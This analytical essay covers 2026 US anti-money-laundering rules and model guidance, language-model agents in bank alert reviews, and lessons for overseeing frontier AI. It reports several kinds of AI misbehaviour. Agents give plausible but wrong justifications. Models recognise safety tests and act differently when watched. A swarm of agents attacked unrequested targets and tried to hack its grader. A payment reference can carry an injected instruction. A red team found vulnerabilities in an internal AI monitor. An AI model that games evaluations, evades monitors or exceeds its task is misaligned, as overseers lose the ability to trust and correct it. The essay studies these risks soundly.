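Letting analysts dismiss alerts without recording a reason probably saves less time than it seems to. At the 19 large banks in the 2017 survey, staff dismissed about 15 million alerts in a year. Spending two minutes noting a reason for each would take about 250 full-time jobs, less than 2% of the banks' compliance staff. Long memos on complicated cases take longer, but reviewers most need to know the analyst's reasoning in those cases. The Dutch central bank fined bunq partly because its analysts had closed alerts without giving a reason. In the US, leaving out the reason would not in itself break a rule.

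Past decisions are also less useful for training a model when staff did not record their reasons. The model can still learn that staff closed an alert, but nobody can later tell careful dismissals from careless ones and correct the labels.

### Establishing a program and maintaining it

FinCEN proposed its new program rule on 7 April 2026. The rule would apply to eleven kinds of financial firm, from banks to casinos. It replaces a 2024 proposal that drew 86 comments. Some commenters objected that the earlier version would raise costs without improving programs, and feared that examiners would penalise banks for moving staff away from low-risk customers.

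Under the 2026 proposal, a program is effective if the bank establishes it and maintains it. To establish a program, the bank must have four things:

- internal policies and controls based on an assessment of its own risks;
- independent testing;
- a compliance officer located in the United States;
- continuing staff training.

To maintain the program, the bank must carry it out "in all material respects".

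The turn to results is smaller than FinCEN's language suggests, because this definition of "effective" doesn't include results. In 2020 FinCEN had considered a definition that also required programs to give the authorities information with "a high degree of usefulness". Under the 2026 version, a bank could have a legally effective program without any evidence that the police had ever used its reports. Leaving usefulness out is defensible, since a bank can't control what investigators do with a report and seldom finds out.

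The distinction between establishing and maintaining a program matters most for enforcement. If a bank has properly established its program, FinCEN could take action under the program rule only for a "significant or systemic" failure to implement it. The same limit would apply to the banking agencies when they demand major changes using powers delegated by FinCEN. The limit would not apply if the bank had failed to establish a proper program. It would protect only banks, and only from civil action.

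FinCEN gives examples of what could count as a serious failure to implement a program. A monitoring system might fail to capture material volumes or types of transactions, or a bank might consistently ignore warnings because it lacks the resources to act on them. These examples closely match the failures at TD and U.S. Bank, so the new standard would probably not have protected either bank from enforcement. Supervisors could also have argued that TD failed to establish a proper program, because a bank must update the program's design as its risks change. TD began offering Zelle payments in 2017 but had no monitoring scenario designed for them until 2023.

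The change would therefore matter most well before any penalty, when examiners decide whether to order a bank in writing to fix a problem. Examiners could still comment informally on smaller problems, and a bank that ignored those comments would risk formal action later.

### Thirty days' notice and credit for AI

Before taking a significant supervisory action under delegated powers, a banking agency would have to give FinCEN 30 days' written notice and the relevant examination papers. The agency would have to consider FinCEN's views but would not have to follow them, and it could give shorter notice when dealing with an unsafe or unsound practice.

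FinCEN hopes this procedure will make supervision more consistent. It might, given that bankers complained in 2021 that different examiners at the same agency gave them conflicting answers. But FinCEN would receive notice only when an examiner wanted to act, so it would get no notice of a serious problem that a lenient examiner overlooked. The procedure is therefore better at restraining strict examiners than at correcting lenient ones.

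FinCEN's director would consider how useful a bank's information had been to law enforcement when deciding whether to act against the bank or reviewing another agency's plan to do so. The director would also give credit for innovative work with "demonstrable outputs", including effective use of AI. FinCEN adds that responsible experiments with new technology will not by themselves put a bank at greater risk of a significant action. This assurance is firmer than the 2018 joint statement, in which the agencies said only that they would not "necessarily" act on what a pilot revealed.

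FinCEN doesn't specify what a bank must show to get the credit. A large number of reports is the easiest output to demonstrate, and a model trained on defensive filings will produce many. A random sample of the alerts the model closed would be much better evidence, particularly if the bank could also show that the model found more reportable cases per thousand reviews than the old rules did.

FinCEN also said that it shared certain concerns from banks that the model risk management approach "may be overly burdensome and ill-fitted to address illicit finance risks". It had never been a party to the 2011 guidance, and it promised to work with the banking agencies on this. The agencies replaced the guidance ten days after FinCEN issued its proposal.

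### The old and new model guidance compared

The Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC replaced both the 2011 guidance and their 2021 statement on AML systems with new guidance, SR 26-2, dated 17 April 2026.

| | 2011 guidance and 2021 statement | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that uses theories and assumptions to turn data into estimates; banks decide how to class their AML systems | A complex method of this kind; simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them do not count |
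| Model risk | Harm from wrong or misused output | Adverse financial consequences |
| Evidence of a sound design | Review of the design, data and assumptions, with sensitivity tests | Theory matters for some models; interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical for others |
| Timing | Review at least once a year; validate material changes before use | Varies with the model; validation normally comes before first use |
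| If a bank does not comply | No force of law, but some examiners treated the guidance as binding | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance alone |

The new definition settles part of the argument over the bank whose examiners expected it to validate about 60 rules. The cash-deposit rule is not a model if staff chose its $7,000 limit from experience, but it might be one if they calculated the limit from the statistical distribution of past deposits, because the definition excludes only rules with no statistical theory behind "their design or use". A bank could therefore bring a rule under the guidance by choosing its threshold more carefully. This should rarely matter in practice, since supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance.

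A score learned from data still counts as a model. The agencies also regard models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements as generally riskier, and they want closer oversight of more important models. A machine-learning system that monitors customers at a large bank should therefore remain a high priority for validators. The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI.

The change in how a bank can justify its design suits machine learning, because developers of gradient-boosting models don't start from a theory of how launderers behave. A validator can now look at which features drive the scores, or compare the model with a simpler one, instead of looking for such a theory. Neither check solves the problem of unreliable labels, though, since two models trained on the same past reports may agree because both have learned the analysts' mistakes.

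The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks generally fall outside it unless they have unusually many or complex models. By replacing the 2021 statement, the agencies also removed some useful reassurances, such as their acknowledgement that AML systems lack information about outcomes. A bank can still reach the same conclusions under the new text, but now has to argue for them from general principles.

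Despite their promise not to criticise, the agencies can still act on violations of law, and on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner can no longer object merely because a bank did not validate its system as the guidance describes, but can object that the system misses suspicious activity because nobody tested it. To prove this, the examiner has to find activity that the system did not flag. Such evidence is scarce, and missed activity is what examiners already knew least about, so the change makes their work harder.

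The federal change does not affect New York's Part 504, whose testing and certification duties remain in force.

### The Federal Reserve's version

The Federal Reserve did not join the other banking agencies when they proposed program rules alongside FinCEN's in April. It published its own proposal on 7 July 2026, after its board approved it six to one, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Joins Banking Regulators to Overhaul Financial Crime-Fighting Rules* (2026). The proposal would apply to 858 institutions, according to Orrick's *Fed proposes risk-based BSA/AML program requirements for supervised banks* (2026).

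The Federal Reserve's proposal follows FinCEN's in most respects, including the distinction between establishing and maintaining a program and the "significant or systemic" standard. But it doesn't require the board to notify or consult FinCEN. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes that the board gave no reason for the omission, though it asked the public whether to add a similar provision. WilmerHale, in *Federal Reserve Follows (To a Degree) FinCEN and Other Banking Agencies* (2026), regards the omission as a significant departure from the Treasury's goal of making the rules uniform and putting FinCEN in a position to enforce that uniformity.

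The Federal Reserve accepted comments until 8 September. Morrison Foerster still described the program rules as proposals in late October, and the agencies appear not to have issued final versions by early December 2026. FinCEN finished another part of its deregulation in August by permanently exempting US companies from reporting their owners to it. Banks have the new model guidance but still work under the old program rules.

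### The case for moving staff to higher risks

FinCEN argues that banks know their customers better than the government does and should be free to put more effort into the riskier ones. It wants to move away from what it calls a "check-the-box" exercise and give investigators more useful reports. It also hopes banks will feel less pressure to close the accounts of whole categories of customers.

Suppose a team can review 1,000 alerts a month and divides them equally between lower-risk and higher-risk customers. If 2% of the lower-risk alerts and 10% of the higher-risk alerts lead to reports, the team files 60 reports a month. If it moves 300 reviews from lower-risk to higher-risk customers, and the additional alerts also lead to reports 10% of the time, it files 84 with the same staff.

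But the bank knows the 2% figure only because its staff review lower-risk alerts. Suppose launderers start to use accounts that look low-risk and the rate there doubles to 4%. With 200 reviews a month, the team should find about eight cases instead of four. Even at the old rate, chance would produce eight or more in about one month in twenty, so the bank would probably need a few months to be confident that something had changed. If it had stopped reviewing these alerts, it would never find out. Moving staff is sensible as long as the bank keeps reviewing a random sample of lower-risk alerts. FinCEN doesn't prescribe a method for assessing risk, so each bank would largely decide for itself whether to do this.

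The enforcement cases only partly support FinCEN's complaint about technical compliance. Years of examinations did not stop the failures at U.S. Bank or TD, which suggests that process-heavy supervision was not working very well. But the OCC's early complaints about how U.S. Bank validated its monitoring software could also have looked technical, and that software was suppressing alerts.

### An undefined standard

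Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve governor who voted against the July proposal, objected to the new test for formal demands and enforcement. He warned in his *Statement on the Proposal for Bank Anti-money Laundering Programs* (2026) that the test could have unknown effects on the Federal Reserve's ability to establish whether a bank complies. The one-paragraph statement gives no example, though one is easy to find.

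Coinbase Europe failed to monitor nearly a third of its transactions properly for a year, a share large enough to make the failure plainly systemic. But after reviewing the transactions it had missed, the company filed a report on only about one in 11,000 of them, which a defence lawyer could present as a minor lapse. If an American bank were in the same position, its examiner could cite the share of transactions affected and the bank could cite the few reports that resulted, and there is no definition of "systemic" to settle the dispute. The Federal Reserve has asked for comments on whether the term needs clarifying. It clearly does, and the clarification should state whether the share of activity that went unmonitored is enough, or whether examiners must also show what the bank missed.

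The second measure would also depend on knowing which reports were useful. FinCEN's director is supposed to consider whether a bank has given "highly useful information" to law enforcement, but GAO found in 2022 that law enforcement agencies largely don't record when they use a report. No provision in FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) would require them to start. Banks whose staff talk regularly with investigators could collect examples of successful cases, but a bank would have no such evidence if investigators found its reports in the database and used them without telling it.

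FinCEN also doesn't want examiners or auditors to substitute their own judgement for a bank's reasonable judgement. This should prevent arguments over whether a limit of $7,000 is better than one of $6,500. But the auditors at TD were right to question the bank's choice of countries, and the validators were right to criticise how it tested its thresholds. An auditor who is told to defer to the bank may hesitate to press such points, even though FinCEN still expects independent testing to identify problems.

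### FinCEN's answer on "paper programs"

FinCEN anticipated in April that some banks might set up programs that looked complete on paper but did little, and wrote that it did not intend to permit such "paper programs". For example, if a bank's tests showed that a new type of customer was high-risk but the bank kept treating these customers as low-risk, FinCEN would not consider its program reasonably designed. Examiners would also check whether the bank assigned staff as planned, and whether it knew or should have known that it had too few employees.

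This deals well with a bank that ignores its own test results. It is less clear what would happen to a bank that avoids a test that would reveal a problem, as U.S. Bank did when it stopped its below-threshold reviews in 2012. A bank that tested nothing would fail the independent testing requirement. But a bank could test whether staff followed procedures and closed alerts on time without checking what its thresholds missed. FinCEN wants independent tests to use objective criteria, and it could close much of this gap by making the review of a sample of unflagged activity one of those criteria in the final rule.

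## Language models and agents in alert reviews, 2023 to 2026

The model guidance that the US agencies issued in April 2026 covers a learned score that flags a car wash, but not a language model that then reads the alert, looks into the company and recommends what to do. Language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write text of their own. Banks began considering them for compliance after chatbots became popular in 2023. An agent, usually built on a language model, carries out a multi-step task with limited human direction.

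Banks have reason to want language models and agents for alert reviews. Investigators spend much of their day reading customer files, press reports and old case notes and then writing up the result, which a scoring model can't do.

### The car-wash alert with an agent on the case

Suppose the bank gives an agent the alert about four cash deposits just under $10,000.

| Step | What the agent does | What a person decides |
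|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Nothing yet | Which alerts it may handle, which records it may open, and whether it may close a case |
| Evidence | Reads the customer's file, follows the transfers abroad, searches company registers and the press | Nothing |
| Recommendation | Weighs innocent explanations and proposes to close or escalate | Whether to accept the proposal, unless the bank lets the agent close cases alone |
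| Questions | Drafts a message asking where the cash came from | Whether to send it, since careless wording could reveal a report |
| Report | Drafts the suspicious activity report | Whether the facts are right and whether to file |

When the agent escalates a case, a person sees its work and can correct it, but nobody looks again at a case the agent closes on its own after wrongly accepting the story about the full safe. So an agent that only drafts reports is much safer than one that closes alerts, even if both use the same language model. A bank that allows automatic closing needs to investigate a random sample of the closed alerts, just as it would with an ordinary scoring model.

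An agent also reads text that customers can influence. Someone sending money can type almost anything into the payment reference, including an instruction to treat the transfer as harmless. Unlike a fixed rule, a badly protected language model might follow that instruction.

### What banks have reported so far

Few banks have published details of systems that use language models or agents in alert reviews. The OCC has found that early uses of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) and agentic AI focus on productivity and customer service, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Recommends Banks Sharpen AI Defense Tactics*.

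The best-documented case in anti-money-laundering work is OCBC's money-mule system, in which a gradient-boosting model produces the score and a language model explains it. Zhang and colleagues first gave analysts a chart of each feature's contribution, which they found slow to read. The language model now turns the numbers into sentences, such as one about a sudden rise in incoming money compared with the account's usual level. Analysts said they could form a first impression of a case faster, which is useful feedback but not a measurement of time or accuracy.

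The global banks in the Wolfsberg Group see a similar role for language models. In *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II*, they say they want summaries that show investigators what caused an alert and suggest what to do next. Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025) go further in *Co-Investigator AI*, describing a team of specialised agents that plan an investigation, identify the type of crime, gather outside information and draft the report. They claim the system is significantly faster and more accurate than traditional methods.

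Agents may save less time than the marketing suggests. Nasdaq Verafin, which sells software for this work, estimates that false positives take up about 27% of financial crime teams' hours. If that is right, an agent that handled every false positive perfectly would save about a quarter of the teams' time, minus the time spent checking the agent.

### Same alert, different answer

A language model can give different answers to the same question because the software usually picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Even at a temperature of zero, the output can vary because suppliers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can slightly alter the arithmetic, occasionally enough to change a word and everything after it. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, cite a test by Thinking Machines Lab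 in which a large model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero.

Khatchadourian and Franco's own experiment covered five models and three financial tasks, such as answering questions about banks' annual filings. At temperature zero, two small models produced identical output every time, while a much larger one did so only 12.5% of the time. With 16 runs per condition, the larger model's true rate could be from about 4% to 36%. The test was also strict, because a harmless change of wording counted as a failure. They conclude that small models suit regulated work better. That conclusion puts too much weight on repeatability, since a small model can repeat the same error every time.

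*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested whether agents make the same decision each time they review an alert. The agents had to dismiss, investigate or escalate each of 50 synthetic alerts, using a sanctions check, a customer profile and a risk score. The share of alerts that received the same decision in every run ranged from 68% to 100% across models. For Claude Sonnet 4 it was 82%, but the model used the same tools in the same order on only 44% of alerts. Another model got a perfect consistency score without looking anything up.

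These figures aren't a fair ranking of the models, because some had three runs per alert and others eight. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree in 73% of cases, but eight runs in only 43%. The models are also old now. *AMLBench* (2026) tests GPT-6 Astra on tracing money from 24 cryptocurrency incidents, but with only one run per case, so the results can't show how much its answers vary. The benchmark compares several models over three runs each only for Bybit, the largest case, with about 2.6 million transfers.

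These studies also don't measure how consistent human analysts are, and the bunq files suggest that people can be inconsistent too. An agent that changes its decision on one alert in five might still be more consistent than the team it replaces.

A bank could run the agent three times on each alert and close the alert only if all three runs recommend closing it. If the agent has a 90% chance of escalating a particular suspicious alert, one run would miss it 10% of the time, but three independent runs would all miss it only 0.1% of the time. This method would also produce more false alarms, because an innocent alert with a 10% chance of escalation in one run would have a 27% chance in three. It would not help catch a launderer whose alerts the agent wrongly closes every time.

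### When the supplier changes the model

Most banks will rent a language model rather than build one, so the supplier may change the model after the bank has validated it. A supplier can also introduce an error accidentally. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a fault in the software that selects words had caused random anomalies in its model Claude, as Khatchadourian and Franco recount. The fault affected only certain batch sizes, so a single test before launch could easily miss it.

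A bank can check whether an update has changed an agent's decisions by regularly rerunning the agent on a fixed set of old alerts. Suppose the set has 500 alerts, and two runs of an unchanged agent normally disagree on 25. If runs from before and after an update disagree on 50, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The bank can then stop closing alerts automatically until someone has reviewed the differences. The test could still miss a small change in how the agent handles a rare type of crime, so the set should contain a higher proportion of rare cases than the bank normally sees.

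An examiner who arrives a year later can't rely on reruns alone, because the supplier may have withdrawn the old model and the customer's data will have changed. The bank therefore has to save what the agent looked up, what it received and what it wrote at the time. Khatchadourian's own logs recorded the names of the tools but did not consistently keep the information the tools returned, so a reader could not tell from them whether the evidence supported the agents' answers.

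### A good story and a worse decision

An agent can write a clear explanation of why it closed an alert, but the explanation may not describe what determined the decision. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) tests for this by removing a piece of evidence that the model cited as important and asking again. For example, if the model escalated an alert because of deposits just under $10,000, removing them should change its recommendation or at least its explanation. If neither changes, the model was probably relying on something else.

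They tested several systems on simulated alerts, some generated from patterns in a Danish bank's confidential data. The systems' precision and recall imply the following results for every 100 suspicious alerts.

| System | Suspicious alerts escalated | Innocent alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 78 | 355 |
| Gradient boosting | 66 | 91 |
| Network model | 71 | 83 |
| Language model alone | 60 | 134 |
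| Language model with retrieved evidence | 73 | 76 |
| The same, with evidence checks | 75 | 67 |

The language model alone did worse than the older machine-learning methods on both measures. It did much better when it had to base its answers on a file of retrieved evidence and cite that evidence. Software then checked that the citations existed and the amounts matched, and sent faulty answers back for correction.

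The same changes improved the explanations. The language model alone responded properly when evidence was removed in 39% of tests, and the full system did so in 76%. Some of this improvement is to be expected, because the full system already screens its answers with similar tests.

Nearly all of the full system's citations pointed to real items, but the cited items contained the facts stated in only 88% of sentences. If errors fell at random, a ten-sentence narrative would have about a 28% chance of being fully supported. A reviewer who checks only that the citations exist would miss most of these errors.

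*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) reports a more discouraging result. A conventional classifier scored simulated mobile payments for fraud, and an agent then investigated the uncertain ones. The agent could see the payment, the score and the main reasons for it, the accounts' connections, and similar past cases. On a sample split evenly between fraudulent and honest payments, the classifier alone was right 71.7% of the time and the agent 65.0%. When they disagreed, the agent had usually replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and it gave a coherent reason every time.

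Both studies used artificial data, which can be misleading. An early version of Sharma's classifier was almost perfect because it had learned a quirk of the simulator, which made the sender's balances add up for over 99% of frauds but only about 21% of honest payments. Sharma removed those balances before running the comparison. A supplier that tests its product on simulated crimes could make the same mistake without noticing.

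Software simpler than a language model can also invent evidence. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) describes a monitoring system that drafts passages for suspicious activity reports from a template. When an alert was based on an overall indicator rather than particular payments, the system wrote "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s)". The developers changed the system to state that it had identified no transaction. An attentive reader would have noticed the zero, but a language model might have made the same error in a smoother sentence that was harder to catch.

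### Can the reviewer catch it?

Banks usually respond to these worries by saying that a person makes the final decision. How much this helps depends on whether that person checks the AI's work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as AI-generated. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

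An analyst may only have to press a button to accept a proposal to close an alert, while rejecting it means investigating the case and writing up the reasons. A bank could even out the effort by asking the analyst to record one fact from the original documents before closing. It could also add some alerts with known errors and count how many the analysts catch, which would measure over-reliance in its own staff rather than in volunteers.

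*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), a study of investment advice, found that human advisers endorsed 13% to 14% of high-risk, fraudulent investments, while AI models endorsed almost none. The advisers saw the warning signs in a short scenario, whereas someone reviewing an alert has to search a customer's accounts for them. Still, the study undermines the assumption that adding a person always makes a decision more cautious.

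Some banks will be tempted to have a second AI check the first. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined 4,551 judgments by language models overseeing compliance tasks. When given long, detailed accounts of how the work was done, some overseers confidently rejected correct work, though they did not miss more errors. Adding a single label removed only part of this effect.

For a bank, this would mean sending too many alerts about legitimate activity back to people, which is usually less dangerous than closing too many alerts about real laundering. But a high overall catch rate would hide the problem, so the bank has to measure separately how often the checker rejects good work and how often it accepts bad work.

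### Left out of the US guidance

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their April guidance in a footnote, because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The same footnote in the Federal Reserve's letter says that banks should still use their ordinary risk management to choose suitable controls. The guidance can therefore cover only part of a system. If an American bank copied OCBC's design, the guidance would cover the score but not the written explanation. If the bank used an agent that could override the score, the guidance would not cover the component that makes the decision.

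The OCC (2026) promised in its news release that the three agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". Davis Polk took the exclusion to mean that later guidance would set out principles for AI, although the agencies had committed only to asking questions. In May the OCC repeated the promise in a report on risks to banks, which also listed explainability and validation among the problems with more advanced AI (Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*). The agencies appear not to have issued the request by early December 2026.

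By June, examiners were asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which credits Reuters. They wanted to understand how banks used the technology and were not yet prescribing how banks should use it (The Financial Express's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*).

On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for what it calls "Super Intelligence". The term follows an executive order and covers what US law had called artificial intelligence, so it doesn't imply a system is smarter than people. The OCC prepared the document with AI help, and a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

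The framework's most useful idea is that controls may depend on what could go wrong and how much authority the system has, rather than on how sophisticated it is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced one that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, an agent that closes alerts should get more scrutiny than one that summarises them.

The consequences of closing an alert are unusually hard to see. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the OCC's framework lets banks consider whether they can reverse a decision. A bank can in principle reopen any closed alert, but it won't unless something draws attention to the case. A bank could therefore rate its agent as low-risk because nobody discovers the agent's mistakes.

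The framework distinguishes between a person who approves each action beforehand and one who watches the system and can step in. It also notes that models may vary between runs and that suppliers may update them continuously, and it suggests adapting the checks to these changes. But it sets no expectations for banks, and they don't have to assess themselves against it. It also doesn't specify how many closed alerts a bank should sample.

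The umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, also published questions and risk tiers for examiners in September (Pape (2026), *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). According to PYMNTS's *Banks Can't Outsource Judgment to Algorithms*, the Treasury has released resources to standardise AI terms and strengthen oversight, and an associated framework can include hundreds of control objectives. A long list helps a bank avoid omissions, but it can also make the two or three tests that matter most for alerts harder to pick out.

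The federal agencies have also proposed new guidance on suppliers, which matters for banks that rent their models. Comments are due by 16 December 2026, and the guidance will not be binding (Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026)).

### Testing under supervision elsewhere

In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed AI risk management guidelines for all financial institutions that cover generative AI and agents. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority opened a sandbox for generative AI in 2024, where banks can try their systems with technical help and feedback from supervisors. In 2025 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority started AI Live Testing, which supports firms as they try AI under real market conditions.

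Supervised testing suits alert reviews better than another set of general principles would. A supervisor could give agents from several banks the same alerts, with deliberate errors in the files, and compare the results. No single bank can make this comparison, because it sees only its own cases. The weakness is that banks volunteer for such programmes, and those with the best controls are probably the most willing.

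The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) has not yet started direct supervision, but the coming EU rule on meaningful human intervention will also apply when an AI agent advises a bank to drop a customer.

### Will cheap drafting mean more reports?

Cheaper drafting gives banks a reason to file on weaker suspicions. In the earlier threshold example, if an agent cut the cost of a report from $100 to $20, the bank would file whenever the chance of crime was at least 0.02%, down from 0.1%.

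Agents make investigations cheaper too, but in Takáts's model this doesn't cancel the effect. If software cut the costs of monitoring and reporting by 80%, the range of fines that makes the bank report selectively would also fall by 80%, from about $35,000–$137,000 to about $7,000–$27,000. A fine of $100,000, which was within the old range, would then make the bank report everything. To restore selective reporting, the authorities would have to lower fines or introduce Takáts's fee.

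Real banks may behave differently. An agent that looks harder for innocent explanations could help a bank close more alerts with confidence. The Wolfsberg Group wants banks to identify their weak, defensive filings and account for them when training new models. The US agencies have also told banks they can stop some routine repeat reviews, which should reduce filings. But an agent can also make a weak suspicion read like a strong one, so investigators who now judge a report partly by the care that went into writing it would lose that clue.

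No published data separate the effect of automated drafting from these other causes. US filings rose 8% in 2025, but they had been rising for years before banks had such tools. The effect would also be slow to appear in national totals. Ten filers accounted for about 45% of the 4.7 million reports in fiscal 2024, an average of about 210,000 each. If one of them started using an agent and filed 20% more, the national total would rise by less than 1%. If all ten did, it would rise by about 9%, still similar to the growth in 2025.

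FinCEN could find out more easily than anyone else. It could add a box to the report form for banks to indicate whether software drafted the narrative, then compare how filings changed at banks that adopted the tool with how they changed at similar banks that did not. It would also need to check whether investigators used the additional reports, because a rise in filings could mean that the agents had found more crime.

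## Which lessons about testing and explanation apply to more capable AI

Banks and their supervisors have spent fifteen years working out how to check software that looks for money laundering. Four of their lessons might help people who oversee frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems:

- Judge a system by a sample of its results, including cases it did not flag.
- Ask for the explanation that a particular reader needs, not for transparency in general.
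- Match the amount of retesting to the size of a change, or useful updates will be late.
- Expect new technology to outgrow any definition of a "model".

Each lesson held in banking under particular conditions. For example, monitoring software does one narrow job and works the same way whether or not an examiner is watching. Frontier models meet some of these conditions but clearly not others.

### Sampling the work of an agent

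Frontier models increasingly work as agents on long tasks, and people can't read everything they do. Developers therefore typically use a second AI system as a monitor, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models before their release. The monitor reads the agent's actions and the text in which the agent plans them, and tries to stop the agent before it causes harm. This is a lot like transaction monitoring. Reviewers who look only at what the monitor flags won't learn what it misses, so they also need to check a random sample of unflagged work.

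Sampling may even work better for AI agents than for banks. A bank analyst often can't tell where a customer's money came from, but someone reviewing an agent can compare its instructions with the commands it ran, which will often show whether it did something it shouldn't have.

Outsiders can also test the monitor directly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and the research group Redwood Research did so in a three-week exercise inside OpenAI. They found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

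Sampling is weakest against rare disasters. If reviewers check 3,000 random tasks and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one task in 1,000 goes wrong. That rate is useful for everyday faults, such as an agent opening files it has no reason to read. To be as confident that fewer than one task in a million goes wrong, they would have to check about 3 million. Reviewing tasks afterward also can't undo the damage if an agent wrecks critical infrastructure, whereas a bank can reopen a closed alert.

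The sample also has to come from the use being assessed. In its 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve says model development generally begins with a clear statement of purpose, and suggests further analysis when a bank extends a model to a new use. A money-mule detector has an obvious purpose, but a frontier model may write software for one customer and summarise medical papers for another. Finding no errors in a sample of the software work is little evidence that the medical summaries are reliable. Developers can still use the banks' method if they treat each major use, with its own permissions, as a separate system to sample.

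### When a model suspects a test

The cash-deposit rule raises the same alerts during an examination as on any other day, but a frontier model may behave differently when it is tested. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often recognise a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). People who build tests therefore need realistic data, because inconsistencies can reveal to a model that it is being tested.

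A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave any differently. To know how far tests mislead, an evaluator would also have to know how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work, and how that suspicion changes its behavior. For example, a model might misbehave in 2% of the tasks it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test.

| | Share of tasks in which the model suspects a test | Overall rate of misbehaviour | Expected cases in 1,000 tasks |
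|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 96% | 0.08% | About 1 |
| Real work | 5% | 1.9% | 19 |

With these invented numbers, an evaluator who ran 1,000 tests would have about a 45% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. But if the model treated real work as a test as often as it did actual tests, the tests would be accurate. A model's ability to recognise tests is therefore a good reason to distrust a clean result, but it doesn't by itself show that the result is wrong.

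Sampling real work avoids much of the problem, because reviewers can choose the tasks after the model has finished them. A bank could safely test a rule on last year's transactions, but an AI developer should trust such tests less and give more weight to samples of real work. But the model has to be in use already, so the developer should start with few users and narrow permissions.

Reviewers of real work still need usable evidence, which may be getting scarcer. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report from the AI Security Institute, drew on 25 expert interviews and warned that AI oversight was likely to become harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported from the institute's own tests of frontier models that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor were weakening, some faster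 than the researchers had anticipated. The December findings deserve more weight because they are measurements, not forecasts. The institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

Banks have always had to worry that launderers would adapt to their software, but the software itself never interfered with a test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. He writes that a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated their performance. Evaluators therefore have to protect the scoring as well as the test questions, which bank validators rarely had to think about.

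### Explanations for different readers

In banking, a partial explanation was often good enough because an investigator could check it against the customer's account. An AI agent's stated reasons may be wrong, as they sometimes were in the experiments on alert reviews, but a person reviewing a single task can likewise treat them as leads and check them against what the agent did.

This is much harder when the question is whether a company's models are safe overall. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, considers what different readers would need. Safety researchers at rival companies need enough detail to try a method on their own models. Scientists outside the industry need enough evidence to draw their own conclusions, and they gain less from moving fast than company employees do. Anyone who wants to judge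 the evaluators also needs to see their methods, since a company could otherwise choose friendly evaluators.

Cotra recommends publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Frontier AI lacks the agreed method of validation that banking had, so this is sensible even though it resembles the general transparency that the banking lesson warns against. There is no settled way to measure whether a system would try to undermine human control, and Cotra considers the companies' safety claims too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Publishing more helps because nobody knows in advance which reader will find the mistake. Once the field has standards, it can tailor explanations more closely.

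In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR thought the survey Anthropic cited on internal use of its models provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. The report also relied substantially on unpublished evidence, only some of which METR had seen. Outsiders can learn what a company believes from a general summary of this kind, but they can't use it to check whether the company is right.

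Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it withholds some information because it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training, because it is commercially sensitive. Banks also keep suspicious activity reports from customers, but bank supervisors can read them. Secrecy towards the public is much easier to accept if an independent reader can see the full evidence.

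### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is a good test of whether AI developers have such a reader. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They put in roughly half a year of one person's work and held about fifteen interviews.

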